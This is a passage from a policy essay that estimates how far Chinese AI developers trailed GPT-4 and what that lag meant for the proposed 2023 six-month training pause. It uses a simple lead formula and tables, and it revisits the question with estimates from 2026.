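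A company that held back a finished model for a few months, as OpenAI had, is a more likely exception than a hidden military project. Such a company could have matched GPT-4 by September 2023 without outsiders noticing at the time. Allowing for both possibilities, the chance that an undisclosed model had matched GPT-4 by then seems to be a few per cent for China and well under one per cent for Russia or Iran.

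### Stolen models and the years since 2023

Most of this argument would not apply to a stolen model. A spy who copied GPT-4's weights could run the model on a few servers without having to train it. Google (2026) had not observed state-backed hackers directly attacking frontier models in the preceding months, and the copying attempts it saw came from private firms. But that is only one company's view of a short period, and a victim may not notice a skilled theft. Stealing GPT-4 would also not have given the thieves the experience of building a model, which they would have needed to develop a better one.

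More than three years have now passed, and secrets on this scale get harder to keep as staff change jobs, fall out with their employers or emigrate. If a country had secretly matched GPT-4 in 2023, its engineers would also have taken what they knew to other employers, and its companies should have caught up sooner than outsiders expected. Instead, the first Chinese companies to match GPT-4 did so in May or June 2024 and published their methods, and the first known Russian match came in 2025.

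This reasoning applies only to 2023, when a training run of GPT-4's size took up a large part of any country's best hardware. Lee calculates that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month by December 2025. A government with a fraction of that capacity could now train a model like GPT-4 as a side project, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

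## Working out what the lag meant for a pause

China lagged behind GPT-4 by about 14 months, more than twice the length of the proposed six-month pause. The American lead remaining after the pause would also have depended on how fast Chinese developers progressed during it and whether it lasted longer than six months. A short formula combines these quantities.

### The lead left after six months

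Suppose a follower is L months behind, so that at its usual speed it needs L months to reach the leaders' present level. The leaders stop for T months, and meanwhile the follower moves at a fraction s of its usual speed. It makes up sT months of the gap, so the remaining lead is:

lead = L − sT

If a follower is seven months behind and works at half speed during a six-month pause, the leaders keep a lead of 7 − 0.5 × 6 = 4 months. A negative result means the follower has passed the leaders by that many months of its own normal progress.

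The table uses three lags. Two months is the gap Robin Li claimed in April 2023, although he was comparing Ernie Bot with ChatGPT. Seven months is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023, and also about the shortest lag behind GPT-4 that is consistent with the later record. Fourteen months is the best estimate of the lag behind GPT-4.

| Lag before the pause | Follower's speed | Lead after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | Lead gone after |
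|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Full | −4 | −10 | −16 | 2 months |
| 2 months | Half | −1 | −4 | −7 | 4 months |
| 7 months | Full | 1 | −5 | −11 | 7 months |
| 7 months | Half | 4 | 1 | −2 | 14 months |
| 14 months | Full | 8 | 2 | −4 | 14 months |
| 14 months | Half | 11 | 8 | 5 | 28 months |

Schmidt's and Ackman's objection to a six-month pause holds if the rival is two months behind, but not if it is 14 months behind, because the United States would still have led by eight months when the pause ended. Russia, about 24 months behind, would still have been 18 months behind.

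The formula is slightly unfair to the leaders, because it assumes that they make no progress at all. The letter would have stopped only training runs beyond GPT-4, so OpenAI could have gone on testing new methods on smaller models and preparing its next big run. If the leaders still move at a fraction r of their usual speed, the lead becomes:

lead = L − (s − r)T

With r at a quarter (an invented figure), a full-speed follower that started seven months behind would end 2.5 months behind instead of one month. The true value of r may have been higher, because most people in the debate that *Pause For Thought* describes expected AI companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run anyway. Some critics concluded that the pause would be useless, but if it would have stopped almost nothing, it could not have reduced America's lead by much either.

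Chips would have kept improving too. When the pause ended, companies could have used the better chips to train a much larger model immediately, a problem known as compute overhang. Scott Alexander counts this against a pause, because sudden progress leaves less chance to find faults in weaker systems first. But the overhang would have helped the leaders recover some lost time, since they could buy the best new chips and Chinese companies could not.

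### Renewing the pause

The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, acknowledged in its answers to questions about the letter that the new institutions it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that a pause would help build the political will for them. But a government that had stopped training because the rules were not ready would have faced the same argument again when the six months ended in September.

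Several critics doubted that a pause would end after six months. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, asked why the letter proposed six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume. (Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI, but was speaking for himself.) Henry Kautz, another computer scientist, replied in the comments that it was "wishful thinking" to think a government moratorium would end after six months. He predicted years of lost funding for American and European research while China kept going. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the later debate, pointed to supposedly temporary bans that had become permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests.

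This is a better argument than the claim that China was close, because it works even if China was far behind. If China was 14 months behind and kept going at full speed, renewing the six-month pause once would have left America two months ahead, and renewing it again would have left America four months behind. On those numbers, a supporter of the letter can comfortably defend a six-month pause, but can only just defend a year-long one.

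This reasoning assumes that nobody would have reacted as the lead shrank. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, expected progress elsewhere to set a deadline for it, with political pressure to resume growing as rivals approached. If Belrose was right, the United States would probably have ended the pause before it was overtaken. The harm would then have come from a sudden restart, because a government that ends a pause in a hurry is unlikely to lift it gradually, and companies would have had months of unused computing power ready to use.

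### Would followers have slowed down?

There are good reasons to think that a pause would have slowed Chinese developers too. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that much of these developers' progress came from reproducing foreign work. Alexander wrote in 2023 that China had so far "just copied US advances", and that it remained to be seen whether it could do cutting-edge research. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, adds in *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* that many Chinese models took their basic design from open models, especially Meta's Llama series, and that developers would have had a much harder time using only Chinese technology.

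But most of this help would have continued. The largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in July 2023, took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train (70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text). That was a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's total, so the pause proposed in the letter would not have covered it. GPT-4 would also have stayed available, since the institute stated that the pause did not cover systems already on the market. Chinese developers could have kept studying GPT-4's answers and training on them, at least where they could get around OpenAI's restrictions. Chips would have been no harder to buy unless the United States had tightened its export controls at the same time. Some participants in the 2023 debate did want to enforce a pause by refusing chips to countries that would not take part, but the letter did not ask for this.

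The events of 2023 are a fairly good guide to s. No model overtook GPT-4 on Epoch's index until early 2024, so for about a year followers had nothing better to copy, much as they would have had during a pause. Chinese developers were still well short of GPT-4 at the end of September 2023 and did not match it until May or June 2024. Their speed over that period was by definition their usual speed, which suggests that s would have been close to 1, not one half, while they were still working towards GPT-4. The 14-month lag already includes the effect of having only GPT-4 to copy.

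The comparison is not perfect, because in 2023 everyone expected OpenAI to release something better soon. Belrose thought that governments outside a pause would invest heavily in order to leap ahead, and that the least cautious researchers would move there or work for laboratories there remotely. In the formula, that would put s above 1. The speed a follower needs to draw level by the end of the pause is:

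s = L ÷ T

For a lag of 14 months and a pause of six, s must be about 2.3. For a lag of ten months, the right figure if Zhipu's GLM-4 equalled GPT-4 in January 2024, s must be about 1.7. In either case, China would have had to roughly double its speed within weeks of the letter. But Chinese companies already had strong reasons to hurry in the spring of 2023, and new government money would have taken months to produce trained models. For a lag of seven months, s need only be about 1.2, so a modest extra effort could have been enough.

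### Reaching GPT-4 is not overtaking it

The letter set its limit at GPT-4's level, so a follower that complied could have cut the lead to zero but not overtaken the leader. The negative numbers in the table apply only to a follower that ignored the letter and trained a better model.

Copying GPT-4's answers can bring a model closer to GPT-4's level, but a developer trying to surpass GPT-4 has much less to copy. Suppose a follower starts a six-month pause two months behind, moves at full speed until it draws level, and then slows to half speed because it has to find its own way. It spends two months catching up and four months going beyond GPT-4, so it finishes two months ahead instead of four. Under the same assumption, a follower that starts a year-long pause seven months behind finishes two and a half months ahead instead of five.

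The critics' fear still applies in these cases, but less strongly. Ackman worried about an enemy with better AI than America's, and a rival progressing at even half speed would overtake America if the pause lasted long enough. That would take longer than a simple comparison of lags suggests, and a rival as far behind as China was in March 2023 would not have done it within the six months.

### China's own rules

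The Chinese government was also slowing its developers down. It published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Companies needed official approval before they could offer a chatbot to the public. MERICS reports that the first eight approved models, led by Ernie Bot, became public only in August, and attributes China's late start to these heavy requirements.

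That explanation fits the late public launches better than it fits the quality of the models. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March, before the draft rules existed, and it was already well behind GPT-4. The rules covered services for the public, so a company could still train a large model and test it with its own staff. The rules would have reduced s only indirectly, by denying developers revenue and training data from ordinary users' conversations, and by taking up engineers' time with filtering. Beijing also did not withhold approval for long, since MERICS later counted 117 approved models.

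Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, was right when he told Axios that the approval process proved governments could slow the release of AI if they wanted to. But the letter asked for a halt to training, which is harder to observe than a product launch, and China's rules were not evidence that Beijing would accept a halt to training. The rules are evidence against the idea that the Chinese government would have put speed above everything else, because in mid-2023 it chose to make its companies wait even though they were behind.

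### What the lead was for

The institute gave two answers to the objection about other countries. It said six months was too short for them to catch up, which was right for 2023. It also said nobody "wins" by launching, or even developing, AI that is extremely powerful and possibly uncontrollable. Aguirre was still arguing this six months later, when he told Axios that rushing to fundamental disruption was "not necessarily a race you want to win".

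If that is true, an American lead is worth much less than the critics assumed. But a one-sided pause would still not be safe, because a dangerous system built in China would be just as dangerous to Americans as one built in California. The argument is therefore strongest as a reason for everyone to stop, which is what the letter proposed. It also wouldn't reassure someone who thinks the next few models will be controllable and militarily useful, so Schmidt and the institute could have disagreed about the pause even if they agreed on every number in the table.

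Alexander's *Pause For Thought* describes a way to take both concerns seriously, which he calls the surgical pause. The leaders would wait until they were about to build something dangerous and then stop for as long as their lead allowed, rather than stopping at once for a fixed period. In his example, with China two years behind, they would stop for 1.9999 years. In the formula, the leaders would choose a T just under L ÷ s, so that L − sT stays above zero. Alexander's example takes s as 1. If s were 0.5, the same lead would allow a pause of almost four years.

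A late pause would let safety researchers work on the models that matter. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 for this reason. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and Amodei likens studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. But the few alignment researchers Alexander had spoken to told him that they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. A friend of Aaronson's signed the letter because GPT-4 had made colleagues' papers on ChatGPT's safety problems obsolete within a few months.

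Waiting is difficult because somebody has to recognise the right moment and know how large the lead is at that point. Alexander admits that both are uncertain, and reports that supporters of the idea advise caution about them. The estimates from spring 2023 show how hard it is to know the size of the lead. A government that believed Li's estimate of two months would have ended its pause in May, while one that believed Zhou Hongyi's estimate of two years could have continued until 2025, well after China drew level.

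A lead may also shrink even if it goes unused. America did not use its 14-month lead to pause in 2023, yet the gap later fell to as little as four months, by Epoch AI's measure. Someone who had wanted to save the lead for a pause at a more dangerous time would have found most of it gone. This weakens the case for waiting, although a pause in 2023 could have left America with an even smaller lead.

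Alexander notes that a single leading laboratory could in theory carry out a surgical pause alone. For OpenAI, the lead that mattered would then have been over the next company, which was American. Anthropic passed GPT-4 about a year after GPT-4's release, so OpenAI could have paused for six months in 2023 without losing first place. A longer pause would have helped another American company before it helped China.

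### How a close rival changes the argument

A close Chinese competitor is a reason for America not to stop alone, and also a reason to start negotiating sooner, because a smaller lead makes an agreement more necessary. Critics often treated it as a reason to dismiss the letter. With a lag of two months, America could have stopped on its own for only two months before a rival working at full speed caught up, which is hardly enough time to arrange a meeting between governments. With a lag of 14 months, it could have paused for six months, negotiated throughout, and still had an eight-month lead if the talks failed.

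The letter's terms were also fairly attractive to a country that was behind, because only the leaders would have had to stop at once. Zhou described this advantage, perhaps unintentionally, when he said that a pause would not hinder China because it was two years behind. A Chinese developer already level with GPT-4 would have given up as much as OpenAI by joining.

Some Chinese experts did support the letter. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes several signatories from the mainland and Hong Kong. Cai thought people had only a couple of years before AI grew beyond what they could imagine, because progress was "just too fast". Zhang did not agree with everything in the letter but wanted a better system for coordinating the big companies' work, and was worried about job losses. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University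 of Hong Kong, wanted time for education to adapt. His university was asking students not to use AI tools for a semester.

Their support shows that concern about AI was not confined to the West, contrary to what some critics had implied, but it is weak evidence about what China would have done. Ngan's university and another signatory's company, which worked on connected devices, were not trying to build a rival to GPT-4, and signing required them to give up nothing. Other Chinese practitioners criticised the letter for spreading fear. The government and companies such as Baidu and Alibaba would have decided whether to pause, and the signatures did not commit them to anything.

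Alexander sensibly answered this uncertainty by suggesting that governments begin negotiating a treaty and sign only if enough others did. The claim that China would never agree is then no reason to avoid asking, unless the talks would create so much momentum that America signed a bad deal. Negotiating does not reduce the lead, because T stays at zero until the agreement is signed.

### The same sum in December 2026

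The debate has returned, and the lag is now shorter than it was for GPT-4, though estimates vary considerably. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, reached an earlier frontier score 93 days late. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months.

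| Estimate | Lag | Lead after 6 months, follower at full speed | At half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 months | −2.9 | 0.1 |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months | 1 | 4 |
| US government, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 2 | 5 |
| Ahmed, upper figure | 9 months | 3 | 6 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the government's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from fourth place to twelfth on a well-known index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis after the firm added harder tasks and more unpublished ones. In *美国大模型为何再度领先?*, an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, Qi Ruifeng (2026) gives Kimi's new score as 47, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Qi, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new version of the index is fairer and that the gap has been widening since the middle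 of the year. The private and unpublished tests deserve more weight, so the true lag is probably nearer eight months than three.

Even at eight months, a one-sided stop of six months would leave a lead of only two, and a renewal would lose it. Amodei does not propose a stop, though. He wants companies to slow down, and believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the danger. The version of the formula with r covers this case. If the leaders worked at half speed for two years, they would arrive a year later than otherwise. An eight-month follower at full speed would then finish four months ahead:

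8 − (1 − 0.5) × 24 = −4

To keep any lead, the leaders would need s to be below 0.83, or below 0.63 if the lag is really 3.1 months.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue for the same reason that people should ask what the gap would be if America slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. If the American part accounts for a share u of China's progress, and a slowdown or new restrictions remove a fraction c of it, then:

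s = 1 − cu

If half of the progress depends on America (u = 0.5), removing about a third of that help would bring s down to 0.83, and removing about three quarters would bring it down to 0.63. This value of u is invented, and nobody has a good measurement of it. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it probably matters a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

Anthropic similarly argues that Chinese laboratories have talent but lack computing power, and have stayed close to the frontier through distillation and loopholes in the export controls. It competes with those laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the restrictions this argument supports. But the shortage is real. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in 2025 and China had 14%.

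The 2023 objection has also returned. Leavy (2026) makes it in the title *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. With a lag of three to nine months, the objection is much stronger than it was against the original letter. Amodei's plan partly concedes the point. The only step he has committed Anthropic to taking alone is letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He wants limits on the pace of progress to come from coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. OpenAI also supports pacing, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would remove their fear of losing to each other, but it would not change s for a developer in Beijing.
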